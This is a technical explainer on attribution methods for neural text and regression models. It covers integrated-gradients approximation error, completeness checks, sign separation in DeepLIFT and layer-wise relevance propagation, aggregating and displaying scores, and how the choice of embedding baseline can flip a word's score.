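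where $\tilde\phi_i$ is the computed score. For a large BERT model classifying news articles, more than 60 of 100 texts came within 5% in at most 100 steps, and 98 did so in at most 1,000. Yet with 5,000 steps for every text, some errors still exceeded 700%. Extra steps sometimes made the error worse.

Makino and colleagues attribute this to gradients that are close to zero along most of the line but spike in a few narrow places. Evenly spaced points can miss a spike, as happened for one text with 270 steps but not with 870. The spikes may also explain why simple sums consistently outperformed Gauss–Legendre integration in their tests, since low-degree polynomials approximate spiky functions poorly. The errors were concentrated on a few tokens, so an inaccurate integral can give one word a falsely large contribution while the rest of the sentence looks normal.

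They recommend choosing the number of steps separately for each text, for example by doubling it until the error settles. *XU-RS* (2026) did something similar when explaining a language model's output against 128 baselines. It used 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five, a total of 73,216 gradient evaluations. Using 2,048 points for every baseline would have taken 262,144.

### Why the relative error explodes in regression

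The relative error has the output difference in its denominator, so it grows without limit as the prediction approaches the baseline prediction. Suppose a model that predicts star ratings outputs 3.50 for the baseline.

| | Prediction | Output difference | Sum of scores | Gap | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review A | 4.50 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Review B | 3.52 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 250% |

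The integration is equally accurate for both reviews, since each sum is off by 0.05 stars. Review B might contain strong praise that scores +1.25 and a serious complaint that scores −1.18, and an error of 0.05 wouldn't change how anyone reads those scores. Reducing the error to 0.005 with more steps would still leave review B with a relative error of 25%, and for a prediction of exactly 3.50 the formula divides by zero.

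This is less of a problem for classifiers, because an analyst usually explains the winning class, and its score tends to be well above its score at the baseline. Regression predictions often cluster around the average. If the baseline prediction is the mean outcome, the default that Hentschel recommends, many ordinary cases will have a tiny denominator, so a very large ratio isn't evidence that the baseline is wrong. Makino and colleagues explain their largest errors by missed spikes and don't discuss the denominator, but we can't tell from a ratio alone how much each contributed.

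Aghababaei and colleagues used the same formula for their agency regressor, and the errors levelled off at about 300 steps. They preferred a baseline with an output near zero, so the denominator would be small for a text with neutral agency, and the formula could give a large error even when the integration was accurate. The code in Aghababaei's thesis, on which the study is based, divides by the output difference without guarding against this.

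A relative tolerance can also be too loose. When the house in the earlier example was compared with an all-zero input, the output difference was 257,000 dollars and distance to the station scored −8,000. The linear model has no integration error. For a nonlinear model with the same outputs, though, a 5% tolerance would allow a gap of 12,850 dollars, which is enough to reverse the sign of that score.

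The better check for regression is the gap itself, in stars or dollars:

$$\delta = \sum_i \tilde\phi_i - \big(f(x) - f(x')\big).$$

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports this quantity as the completeness delta. An analyst can compare it with the smallest score worth interpreting. If the report discusses contributions of 0.1 stars, a gap of 0.05 is too large and one of 0.002 is fine. To summarize a whole dataset, the paper uses WAPE, which conventionally divides the sum of the absolute gaps by the sum of the absolute output differences. For the two reviews, that gives $0.10/1.02$, or about 10%, whereas the average of the two relative errors is 127.5%.

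A small gap is necessary but doesn't prove that each score is accurate. As *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) points out, errors in different scores can cancel, so the error in the sum is only a lower bound on the total error. If the sum fluctuates as $N$ increases, it may also match the right value by chance. It therefore makes sense to double the number of steps once more after the gap becomes small and check whether any important score changes sign. *Revealing Pathway Interactions* does a similar check by comparing individual contributions with their values at 512 steps.

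Tests that use only the ranking of tokens are no substitute for measuring the approximation error. When Aghababaei and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring words and measured the change in output, the results were almost identical for 50, 100 and 300 steps, although the approximation error fell markedly as the number of steps increased.

### Which output to explain

Many regression models end by mapping the output to a fixed range. A rating model might compute an unbounded score $z$, apply the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and rescale the result to between 1 and 5 stars. The analyst can explain either $z$ or the stars. For classifiers, the corresponding choice is between probabilities and the scores they are computed from, and *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* treats this choice as a separate setting of the method.

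The linear rescaling only multiplies every score by 4. The sigmoid is another matter. Suppose $z = 4g(1 - 2n)$, four times the "not good" model, and the rating is $1 + 4\sigma(z)$. The empty text gets 3 stars and "not good" gets 1.07. Integrated gradients then gives:

| Output explained | "good" | "not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z$, before the sigmoid | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Stars | +0.58 | −2.51 | −1.93 |

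"Good" now has a positive score, although the phrase, the baseline and the model's ranking of texts are unchanged. The sigmoid is steepest at $z = 0$ and flattens as $z$ falls. Along the line from the baseline, "good" raises $z$ at first, where the sigmoid is steep, and lowers it later, where the sigmoid is flatter, so the two effects no longer cancel. The Shapley values for the stars are still 0 and −1.93, because "good" alone gains exactly as many stars as "not good" loses, so the two complete methods, which agreed before the sigmoid was applied, now disagree.

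Methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input can miss most of the effect when the rating is close to either end of the scale. If two words add 4 and 2 to a $z$ that starts at 0, the rating rises from 3 to 4.99 stars. The substitution scores are only 0.47 and 0.06, because either word alone would have raised the rating most of the way. The first-order scores are 0.04 and 0.02. Integrated gradients gives 1.33 and 0.66, which sum to the actual rise of 1.99.

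Explaining the star rating makes sense when people will read or act on it, since the scores are then in units they understand. Explaining $z$ is better for studying how the model combines evidence, because the flat ends of the sigmoid don't shrink the scores. However, a contribution of −4 in $z$ has no fixed value in stars. If the last step rounds the rating to a whole number, gradient methods have to use the value before rounding, since the gradient of a rounded output is zero almost everywhere.

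Analysts should check the model's final step in the code. Aghababaei's thesis describes the agency model as ending in a sigmoid, but the study reports negative agency scores, which a sigmoid can't produce without rescaling. Whichever output the analyst chooses, the completeness check has to use the same one as the gradients. Comparing scores for $z$ with a difference in stars would show a large gap even if the integral were exact.

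## Separating positive from negative contributions

The rating model gave review B 3.52 stars, against 3.50 for the baseline. Suppose that the review's praise scores +1.20 and its complaint −1.18. A bland review in which one word scores +0.02 and every other word scores 0 would get the same prediction, and its scores would satisfy completeness just as well. Let $P$ be the positive total (the sum of all scores above zero) and $N$ the negative total (the sum of all scores below zero). Completeness then requires only that

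$$P + N = f(x) - f(x').$$

This fixes the net and neither of the totals. Any amount added to $P$ and subtracted from $N$ leaves the equation true.

Adding up the scores on each side gives totals, but they can be too small, because a single score may itself be a net amount. The Shapley value of 0 for "good" in "not good", for example, is the average of +1 and −1. With scores of 0 and −1, the positive total is 0, as if the phrase contained nothing positive. An analyst who separates the signs at an earlier stage gets a different answer:

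| Where the analyst separates the signs | Positive total | Negative total | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the finished scores | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| At each point on the integrated gradients line | +0.25 | −1.25 | −1 |
| Within each order of adding the words | +0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| In each term of $f = g - 2gn$ | +1 | −2 | −1 |

The second row counts the half of the line where "good" has a positive slope separately from the half where its slope is negative. The third row averages the rises over the two orders and does the same for the falls. Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on each word's score here, but their positive and negative totals differ if the signs are separated before the contributions are combined into a score. This phrase has no single true positive total, so a reported one means little unless the analyst says how it was calculated.

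### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, introduced DeepLIFT, which can separate positive from negative contributions inside the network. It runs the baseline through the network and records every neuron's activation (output value). It then takes the difference between each neuron's activation on the actual input and its baseline activation, and attributes that difference to the neuron's inputs. For each connection, it divides the contribution by the input's difference from its baseline value. The result, called a multiplier, is like a slope over a finite distance. Multipliers combine across layers as derivatives do in the chain rule, so one backward pass gives the scores for all inputs. These scores satisfy completeness.

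In a linear layer, each contribution is weight times difference, so it's easy to sort contributions by sign. The difficulty comes at the activation function, where positive and negative changes can cancel. Let $\Delta x^+$ be the sum of the positive changes arriving at a neuron, $\Delta x^-$ the sum of the negative ones, and $\Delta x$ their net. The Rescale rule gives both signs the same multiplier:

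$$\Delta y^+ = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}\,\Delta x^+, \qquad \Delta y^- = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}\,\Delta x^-.$$

It works for any activation function with a single input, such as the sigmoid, as *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains. The RevealCancel rule instead measures the effect of each sign with and without the other. If $f$ is now the activation function and $x^0$ the neuron's baseline input,

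$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^- + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0 + \Delta x^-)\big],$$

$$\Delta y^- = \tfrac12\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^-) - f(x^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^+ + \Delta x^-) - f(x^0 + \Delta x^+)\big].$$

This is a Shapley calculation with only two players, one holding all the positive changes and the other all the negative ones.

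A rectifier (ReLU) outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose its baseline input is 0 and the input changes by +3 and −2, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Under Rescale, the multiplier is $1/1 = 1$, so the contributions are +3 and −2. RevealCancel instead averages the effect of each change over the two orders in which they can be applied. The positive change raises the output by 3 if it comes first, but by only 1 if it comes second, because part of it offsets the −2. Its contribution is therefore +2. The negative change has no effect if it comes first, since the output is already 0, and lowers the output from 3 to 1 if it comes second, so its contribution is −1. Under both rules, the contributions sum to 1, the total change in output.

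The rules differ more when the negative change is larger. With changes of +2 and −3, the output stays at 0. Rescale has a multiplier of 0 and passes nothing back. RevealCancel passes back +1 and −1, so the analyst can see that two opposing effects were present. However, Shrikumar and colleagues point out that Rescale is the better rule if activity below a neuron's threshold is only noise, because it suppresses that noise.

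"Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences" also applies the Rescale and RevealCancel rules to a small network that computes $\min(x_1, x_2)$. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$, Rescale gives the whole increase of 1 to $x_1$, as integrated gradients did, while RevealCancel gives half to each feature, as the Shapley calculation did.

Shrikumar and colleagues simulated DNA sequences containing short patterns that the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind to, and trained a network on three tasks, one of which was to detect sequences with both patterns. For this task, Rescale, integrated gradients and gradient times input sometimes gave a clear TAL1 pattern a total score of zero or less, even though the task required that pattern. RevealCancel did not make this mistake. But using RevealCancel throughout the network produced noisier scores than using it only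 in the fully connected layer, with Rescale in the convolutional layers, which act as pattern detectors. On handwritten digits, where the task was to erase up to 157 pixels to turn one digit into another, RevealCancel throughout worked best. The results suggest that separating the signs helps to find features that cancellation would hide. But because these networks were all classifiers, the results don't show that the positive and negative totals would be accurate in a regression model's units, such as stars or dollars.

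A positive change at a neuron can lower the prediction if it passes through a negative weight in a later layer. DeepLIFT accounts for this by letting its positive and negative streams feed into each other. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) tested a version that keeps them separate, passing positive contributions only through positive weights and negative contributions only through negative weights. The backward calculation then converged, so the scores hardly depended on the layers nearest the output.

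DeepLIFT also recombines positive and negative contributions when it reports one score per input. For words that are either present or absent, a network can compute the "not good" model as $g - 2\max(0,\, g + n - 1)$. When both words are present, "good" contributes +1 through the direct route and −1 through the rectifier, which is otherwise inactive, so DeepLIFT reports 0 for "good" under either rule. Recovering the +1 and −1 requires reporting the routes separately. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes this as filtering, in which an explanation includes only what flows through a chosen neuron.

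### The alpha-beta rule

In layer-wise relevance propagation, the shares of the prediction that pass back through the network go by the name of relevance. The alpha-beta rule determines how much of a neuron's relevance goes to the inputs that excited it and how much to those that inhibited it:

$$R_j = \sum_k \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}^+} - \beta\,\frac{z_{jk}^-}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}^-}\right) R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1, \quad \beta \ge 0.$$

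Here $z_{jk}$ is the activation of neuron $j$ times its weight into neuron $k$, and the superscripts pick out its positive and negative parts. Neuron $k$ passes $\alpha R_k$ to its exciting inputs and $-\beta R_k$ to its inhibiting ones, in proportion to their strength. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the rectifier from the DeepLIFT example passes +2 and −1, the same as RevealCancel. The match is a coincidence, as a second rectifier with the same output shows:

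| Rule | Changes of +3 and −2 | Changes of +30 and −29 |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale | +3, −2 | +30, −29 |
| RevealCancel | +2, −1 | +15.5, −14.5 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | +2, −1 | +2, −1 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | +1, 0 | +1, 0 |

The parameters of the alpha-beta rule set the ratio of positive to negative relevance, regardless of how much a neuron's positive and negative contributions offset each other. The model determines only how the positive and negative amounts are each divided among the inputs.

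For regression, this means that the positive and negative totals can't be read as amounts of money, even when the prediction is in dollars. Because $\alpha - \beta = 1$, the scores still add up to the prediction, apart from constants in the network. But suppose a network predicts a price of 317,000 dollars for a house, and its last hidden layer contains neurons that raised the prediction and others that lowered it. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the neurons that raised it get a total of 634,000 dollars and those that lowered it get −317,000, as they would for any other house with the same predicted price. One layer further back, each neuron's score is again split into a part twice its size and a part equal to its size with the opposite sign. The total of the absolute scores therefore triples with every layer, except where positive and negative relevance meet at the same neuron and cancel.

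Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ avoids the inflation by dropping the opposing evidence. If the whole network uses this setting, every input gets a score that is either zero or has the same sign as the output. Higgs and colleagues explain that the rule implicitly compares each neuron with a baseline in which its exciting inputs have shrunk but its inhibiting inputs are unchanged, so the inhibiting inputs contribute nothing to the difference.

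In their network for the Lorenz-63 system, they used this setting only in the layer next to the output. That alone reduced the correlation with gradient times input to 0.68, compared with 0.95 for two other propagation rules that keep both signs. One of these, the gamma rule, amplifies positive weights without discarding negative ones. With $\gamma = 1$, it would double the +3 in the rectifier example to +6 and then scale +6 and −2 to sum to 1, giving +1.5 and −0.5. Higgs and colleagues warn that even this amplification can distort the signed balance in weather and climate, where the state depends on competing processes such as forcing and dissipation. They accept positive-only relevance for a network that estimates radar reflectivity, because the output can't be negative and the researchers were mainly interested in extreme values.

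The case for the rule comes mostly from image classification. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) recommends $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ because this setting gives sharp heatmaps that show contradicting evidence. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* reports that the same setting worked well on one image network, while $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ was more stable on a deeper one. It suggests choosing the setting that gives better heatmaps. Heatmap quality is a reasonable criterion if the aim is to locate evidence, but it doesn't show that the sizes of negative scores are accurate.

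Anyone reusing code should also check which sign convention it follows. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, which introduced the rule, adds the two terms and requires $\alpha + \beta = 1$. Both fractions are positive, so with $\alpha = \beta = \tfrac12$ the rectifier would pass +0.5 to each side, and the input that lowered its output by 2 would get a positive score. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) uses this version to keep all relevance positive. That suits a study of how much each part of a text matters, but the scores can't show whether a part raised or lowered the output.

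### From coordinates to words

A method that preserves signs inside the network can still lose them afterwards, when the analyst combines scores. For text, this begins with the $D$ coordinates of each embedding. Suppose two words have these coordinate scores, in stars:

| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Sum | Mean | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word A | +1.4 | −0.9 | +0.5 | +0.25 | 1.66 |
| Word B | −1.4 | +0.9 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 1.66 |

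The norm (the square root of the sum of squares) gives the two words the same score, although one raised the rating and the other lowered it. The sum preserves the sign and the unit, and it satisfies completeness. The mean preserves the sign but divides every score by $D$, so in a model with 768-dimensional embeddings a contribution of half a star becomes 0.00065. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares two options for classifiers, the mean and the norm. Neither satisfies completeness, though multiplying the mean by $D$ recovers the sum.

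*Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) lists two ways to score a word: the sum of the gradient's coordinates, and the dot product of the gradient with the embedding. Both scores have a sign, but only the dot product estimates a contribution. If the gradient is $(2, -1)$ and the word's embedding minus the baseline is $(-0.5, 0.5)$, the gradient's coordinates sum to +1, while the dot product is −1.5. The +1 is the slope for increasing both coordinates equally, but moving from the baseline to the word decreases the first coordinate and increases the second.

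Papers rarely discuss these choices. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, note that most of the literature does not distinguish positive from negative contributions, and that readers often have to look in the code to find out how a study treated them. They compared signed and absolute versions of the same scores on text classifiers. They masked the highest-scoring tokens step by step and measured how much further performance fell than with random masking, averaged over all steps. The classifiers had learned to handle masked text, so the masking itself should not have confused them. These are the results for sentiment classification, where higher is better:

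| Method | Signed | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution score | 51.6 | 16.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| Gradient times input | −3.7 | 7.1 |

Keeping the sign greatly improved two methods but made the third, gradient times input, worse than random. Its scores may often have had the wrong sign on this model, a problem hidden by taking absolute values. Madsen and colleagues add that the comparison may be unfair to absolute scores, because masking only the words that support the predicted class can push the model into the opposite answer, whereas masking by absolute score also removes words that oppose that class.

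After summing over coordinates, the analyst usually has to merge tokens into words, because many models split rarer words into pieces. Suppose a model splits "unhelpful" into "un", which scores −1.2, and "helpful", which scores +0.5. The merged word scores −0.7, so merging reduces the positive total by 0.5 and the size of the negative total by the same amount. If the pieces had scored −0.8 and +0.8, the word would score 0 and look irrelevant.

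Merging pieces by summing their scores never changes the net. It either leaves the positive and negative totals unchanged or shrinks both by the same amount. The totals therefore depend on how finely the model splits the text, and two models with different tokenizers may have different positive totals for the same review for this reason alone. The analyst should merge pieces into whole words before comparing totals. Using only the piece with the largest absolute score is worse than summing, because "unhelpful" would score −1.2 and completeness would fail by half a star.

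### Averaging over a dataset

To describe a model in general, analysts average each feature's scores over many inputs. Opposite scores can cancel here too. In this example, "small" is a virtue in a phone and a fault in a hotel room:

| | Phone review | Hotel review | Mean signed score | Mean absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "small" | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| "clean" | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.1 |

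The mean signed score shows which way a word shifts predictions on average, and the mean absolute score shows how far it shifts them in either direction. "Clean" ranks first by mean signed score, but "small" ranks first by mean absolute score. Averaging the positive and negative scores separately, with scores of the other sign counted as zero, preserves both measures. For "small", this gives $\bar P = +0.3$ and $\bar N = -0.3$. Their sum is the mean signed score, and their difference, $\bar P - \bar N$, is the mean absolute score.

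With some baselines, positive and negative scores cancel by construction. If the reference value is the mean outcome, as Hentschel recommends by default, and the model is right on average, the mean signed scores of all features add up to about zero. In a linear model with the average input as its baseline, each feature's mean signed score is exactly zero. Floor area might add 50,000 dollars to the predicted price of one house and subtract 50,000 from another, and its mean score over the whole town would be zero even if it were the main determinant of price. A mean signed score near zero is therefore not evidence that the model ignores a feature.

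Absolute averages are common in regression studies. Higgs and colleagues describe a reconstruction of South Asian monsoon rainfall by Hunt and Harrison, which maps the mean magnitude of the Shapley values for each historical climate record. A value of 0.1 at some location means that the record changes the predicted rainfall there by 0.1 standard deviations on average, but the map doesn't show whether the record makes the prediction wetter or drier.

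When a model has several outputs, scores can also be averaged across them. Higgs and colleagues summed absolute scores over the three variables that their network forecasts and found that $y$ was the most important input. Most of that importance came from its effect on one output, $z$, which they could see only in the separate scores for each output.

### Displaying signed scores

A display of one prediction should include the positive and negative totals as well as the net. For review B, it could read "baseline 3.50, raised by 1.20, lowered by 1.18, prediction 3.52." A reader can then see that the review is mixed and check the arithmetic. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* suggests a pie chart or histogram for models with few inputs, but a pie chart cannot show negative contributions. Bars extending left and right from zero can show both signs.

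Analysts should keep scores whose sign opposes the overall result. If an analyst removed the complaint's score from review B because the prediction was slightly above the baseline, the remaining scores would imply a rating of 4.70 stars. Aghababaei and colleagues removed scores with opposing signs in their study of agency ratings. An analyst who does the same for readability should report the total of the omitted scores.

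Scores should be coloured on a single scale with zero at its centre. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations* divides all scores by the largest absolute score, so they lie between −1 and +1 and zero stays where it was. Rescaling the scores so that the minimum becomes 0 and the maximum becomes 1 moves zero. Scores of −0.2, 0 and +1.0 would become 0, 0.17 and 1, and the negative word would get the colour for "nothing". If all the scores were positive, the smallest would get that colour. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses red for scores in favour of a class and blue for scores against it, with zero in the middle. In a regression display, the colours should be labelled "raised" and "lowered", because a red word is unfavourable when the model predicts the risk of disease.

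Scaling each text by its own largest score also makes a review whose strongest word contributes 0.05 stars look as vivid as one whose strongest word contributes 1.2. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations* makes the same point about images and suggests taking the maximum over a whole set when the relative sizes of scores matter. There is little reason to rescale regression scores at all, because they are already in stars and the colour bar can run from, say, −1.5 to +1.5 for every review. Words whose scores are smaller in magnitude than the integration error should be grey.

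## Why a learned embedding has no natural zero, and how the baseline flips signs

Changing the baseline can flip the sign of a word's score, and therefore its colour on a scale centred on zero, even when the model and the text stay the same. People can look at a baseline image and argue about whether it shows nothing, but they can't tell whether a vector of 768 learned numbers means "no word" by looking at it.

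### Black pixels

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a black image as the baseline. A black image is a valid input, and most people would agree that it shows nothing, although the paper notes that an image of random noise shows no object either. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* objects that a black baseline gives no credit to black pixels, such as those in the black parts of a killer whale. A blurred copy of the photograph hides the object in a way people recognise, but blurring hardly changes smooth areas, so they get little credit. With a noise baseline, some pixels get little credit because they match the input by chance.

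The choice of baseline has measurable effects. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs, using a test that adds and removes pixels in order of their scores and measures how the network's confidence changes. Integrated gradients got 0.156 with a black image (the usual default), 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy, where higher is better. However, the test has to put something in place of the removed pixels, so it isn't neutral between baselines.

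Still, a black image is black whatever numbers a file uses to store it. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) took a network that reads handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then built a second network that takes values from −1 to 0 and makes identical predictions, changing only the first layer's biases. Integrated gradients gave the same heatmaps for both networks when the baseline was a black image, but different heatmaps when it was a vector of zeros, because zero is white in the second encoding. Embeddings have no equivalent of black against which to check the vector of zeros.

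### Moving the origin

The same construction works for text. Suppose the layer after the embedding table computes $We_t + c$ for each token, where $W$ is a matrix of weights and $c$ a vector of constants. Add any vector $m$ to every row of the table and replace $c$ with $c - Wm$:

$$W(e_t + m) + (c - Wm) = We_t + c.$$

The layer's output is the same as before, so the model's predictions are too. The gradients with respect to the embeddings don't change either. But for a linear model, a word's score against the zero vector was $w \cdot e_t$ and is now $w \cdot e_t + w \cdot m$. Every word's score shifts by the same amount, $w \cdot m$, which can be large enough to reverse some of the signs.

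When Kindermans and colleagues used a checkered pattern as the shift, the pattern appeared in the heatmap for a digit under gradient times input and under integrated gradients with either baseline. The black baseline failed this time because they recomputed it as a uniform image at the lowest pixel value instead of shifting the original black image along with the data. A baseline protects against a shift only if it moves with the inputs. A row of the embedding table and the average of the rows both do so automatically, but the zero vector does not. Kindermans and colleagues add that such failures are harder to notice in language models, where nobody can inspect the result by eye.

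BERT, GPT-2 and many other language models add a learned position vector to each word vector, so subtracting $m$ from every position vector exactly cancels the effect of adding $m$ to every word vector. If the model also uses the embedding table to predict words, each word's output score is the dot product of its embedding with a final state $h$. The shift adds $m \cdot h$ to all of these scores, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) uses this invariance to move the average output embedding to zero during training without affecting the loss. The origin's location in such a model therefore depends on the starting values, the optimiser and any penalty on large weights, not on the training objective.

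Some newer models encode position inside the attention layers instead and may have no constant that can cancel a shift exactly. The origin then affects the computation, but it still doesn't represent a missing word.

The axes are arbitrary in a similar way. Rotating every embedding together with the weights applied to it leaves all the dot products the same. A word's total score against the zero vector therefore stays the same, but the way that score is divided among coordinates changes.

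### When the sign flips

Suppose a model applies the same weights $w$ to every word vector, sums the results and adds a constant. The linear rule then gives a word with embedding $e$ a score of $w \cdot e - w \cdot b$ against a baseline vector $b$. The score is positive if $w \cdot e$ is greater than $w \cdot b$ and negative if it is smaller. So changing the baseline from $b_1$ to $b_2$ flips the sign exactly when $w \cdot e$ lies between $w \cdot b_1$ and $w \cdot b_2$.

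Let $w = (1, -1)$ and the constant be 0.5. The text has two words, "quick" with embedding $(0.6, 0.2)$ and "lazy" with embedding $(-0.1, 0.5)$. Then $w \cdot e$ is 0.4 for "quick" and −0.6 for "lazy", and the prediction is $0.5 + 0.4 - 0.6 = 0.3$. The baseline puts the same vector $b$ in both positions, so the model's output on the baseline is $0.5 + 2\,w \cdot b$.

| Baseline vector | $w \cdot b$ | "quick" | "lazy" | Sum of scores | Prediction minus baseline output |
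|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | +0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 |
| (0.7, 0.1) | 0.6 | −0.2 | −1.2 | −1.4 | 0.3 − 1.7 = −1.4 |
| (−0.2, 0.6) | −0.8 | +1.2 | +0.2 | +1.4 | 0.3 − (−1.1) = +1.4 |

Completeness holds in every row, so it can't help an analyst choose a baseline. "Quick" changes sign between the first two baselines because 0.4 lies between 0 and 0.6. "Lazy" keeps its sign there because −0.6 is outside that range, but it changes sign between the first and third baselines because −0.6 lies between 0 and −0.8. The two non-zero baselines have lengths of about 0.71 and 0.63, close to the 0.63 length of "quick", so they are not extreme vectors.

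Moving the origin has the same effect as changing the baseline. Suppose we subtract $(0.7, 0.1)$ from both embeddings and add 0.6 to the model's constant for each word, so that the prediction is still 0.3. "Quick" is now $(-0.1, 0.1)$ and "lazy" is $(-0.8, 0.4)$, and their scores against the zero vector are −0.2 and −1.2, as in the second row. Two analysts could both use "the zero baseline" on models that behave identically and disagree about whether "quick" raised the prediction.

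In the first version of this model, the zero vector gives the same output as an empty text, 0.5, which could justify using it as the baseline. After the shift, the vector that has the same effect as a missing word is $(-0.7, -0.1)$, so this vector need not be zero. In a transformer there may be no such vector, since deleting a word also changes the positions of the words after it.

The baseline affects these scores only through $w \cdot b$, so $(0.3, 0.3)$ gives the same scores as $(0, 0)$. With the same baseline vector in both positions, the reference value determines both scores. For instance, a reference value of 0.3 requires $w \cdot b = -0.1$ and gives "quick" +0.5 and "lazy" −0.5. This makes the linear case easier than the auction, where many baselines with the same output gave different scores.

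### What survives a change of baseline

"Quick" scores exactly 1.0 higher than "lazy" in all three rows, because we subtract the same $w \cdot b$ from both scores. The baseline therefore doesn't change the signed order in this model, but it does change the order by absolute score, which puts "lazy" first under the first two baselines and "quick" first under the third. A list of the most influential words usually ranks them by absolute score, so it can change completely with the baseline even when the model is linear.

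The words keep the same order by signed attribution only because every position has the same weights and the same baseline vector. If the weights differ by position, subtracting the baseline shifts each word's attribution by a different amount, so the order can change.

With a nonlinear model, the order of the scores can change even if the baseline is the same at every position. For the "not good" model, $f = g(1 - 2n)$, integrated gradients gave "good" 0 and "not" −1 when $g$ and $n$ were both 0 at the baseline. If both are 2 at the baseline, which is possible in a learned space even though no text would produce it, the output there is −6. The output for "not good" is −1, so the scores must sum to +5. As $g$ and $n$ go from 2 to 1, the average slope is −2 for "good" and −3 for "not". Each variable changes by −1, so "good" scores +2 and "not" scores +3, which makes "not" the higher of the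 two instead of the lower.

The simple flip rule also fails, because the baseline now affects the slopes along the path. An analyst can't predict a flip from $w \cdot b$ and has to rerun the method with the other baseline.

### Do unimportant words have short vectors?

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* acknowledges that an all-zero vector isn't a valid text input but defends it as a baseline on mathematical grounds. It argues that training tends to give unimportant words small norms (short vectors), so in the limit a completely unimportant word would have an all-zero embedding. Other researchers have measured trained embeddings, so this claim can be checked against their results.

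The best support comes from skip-gram, an older method that learns word vectors by predicting which words occur near each other. *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira, 2022) measured how much each word reveals about its neighbours by comparing the distribution of words near it with the distribution in the whole corpus. The divergence between the two was lowest for "the", "in" and "and", at 0.04, and exceeded 11 for the most specific word. Squared vector length followed this measure closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.83 for words that occurred more than 1,000 times.

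However, their theory measures distance from a vector that represents the whole corpus, which they estimate by the frequency-weighted average of the word vectors or by the vectors of "the", "of" and "and". Even in this theory, the neutral point is an average or the vector of a very common word, and zero is at best close to it. A word that gives little information about its neighbours may also matter a great deal to a regression model. For example, "not" can appear in almost any sentence, but it can turn a good review into a bad one.

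The evidence for language models is mixed. *Zipfian Whitening* (Yokoi, Bao and colleagues, 2024) argues that models trained with the standard softmax loss, as most language models are, give frequent and uninformative words long vectors, the opposite of skip-gram. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found BERT's rare words far from the origin, whereas *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) found rare words near the origin and frequent ones far away in BERT's multilingual version. The multilingual study used vectors the model computes from context, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but neither supports a general law that unimportant words have short vectors.

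The optimiser may explain part of the disagreement. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, trained the same language models with different update rules for the embeddings. Adam, the usual choice, scales each token's updates separately. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one learning rate for all tokens, and Coupled Adam, their own variant, uses one shared scale. These are the results for a model with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens:

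| Optimiser for the embeddings | Test loss | Length of the mean vector, relative to the average length | Correlation between length and word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 3.03 | 0.82 | −0.66 |
| SGD | 3.00 | 0.02 | +0.76 |
| Coupled Adam | 2.97 | 0.03 | +0.77 |

With Adam, frequent tokens have shorter vectors, as expected under the defence of the zero vector. With the other two optimisers, frequent tokens have longer vectors, although the models predict text about equally well. Adam and Coupled Adam differed in the same way at every model size tested, up to 2.6 billion parameters. A short vector is unlikely to be a reliable sign of an unimportant word if its length depends on how the optimiser scales its steps.

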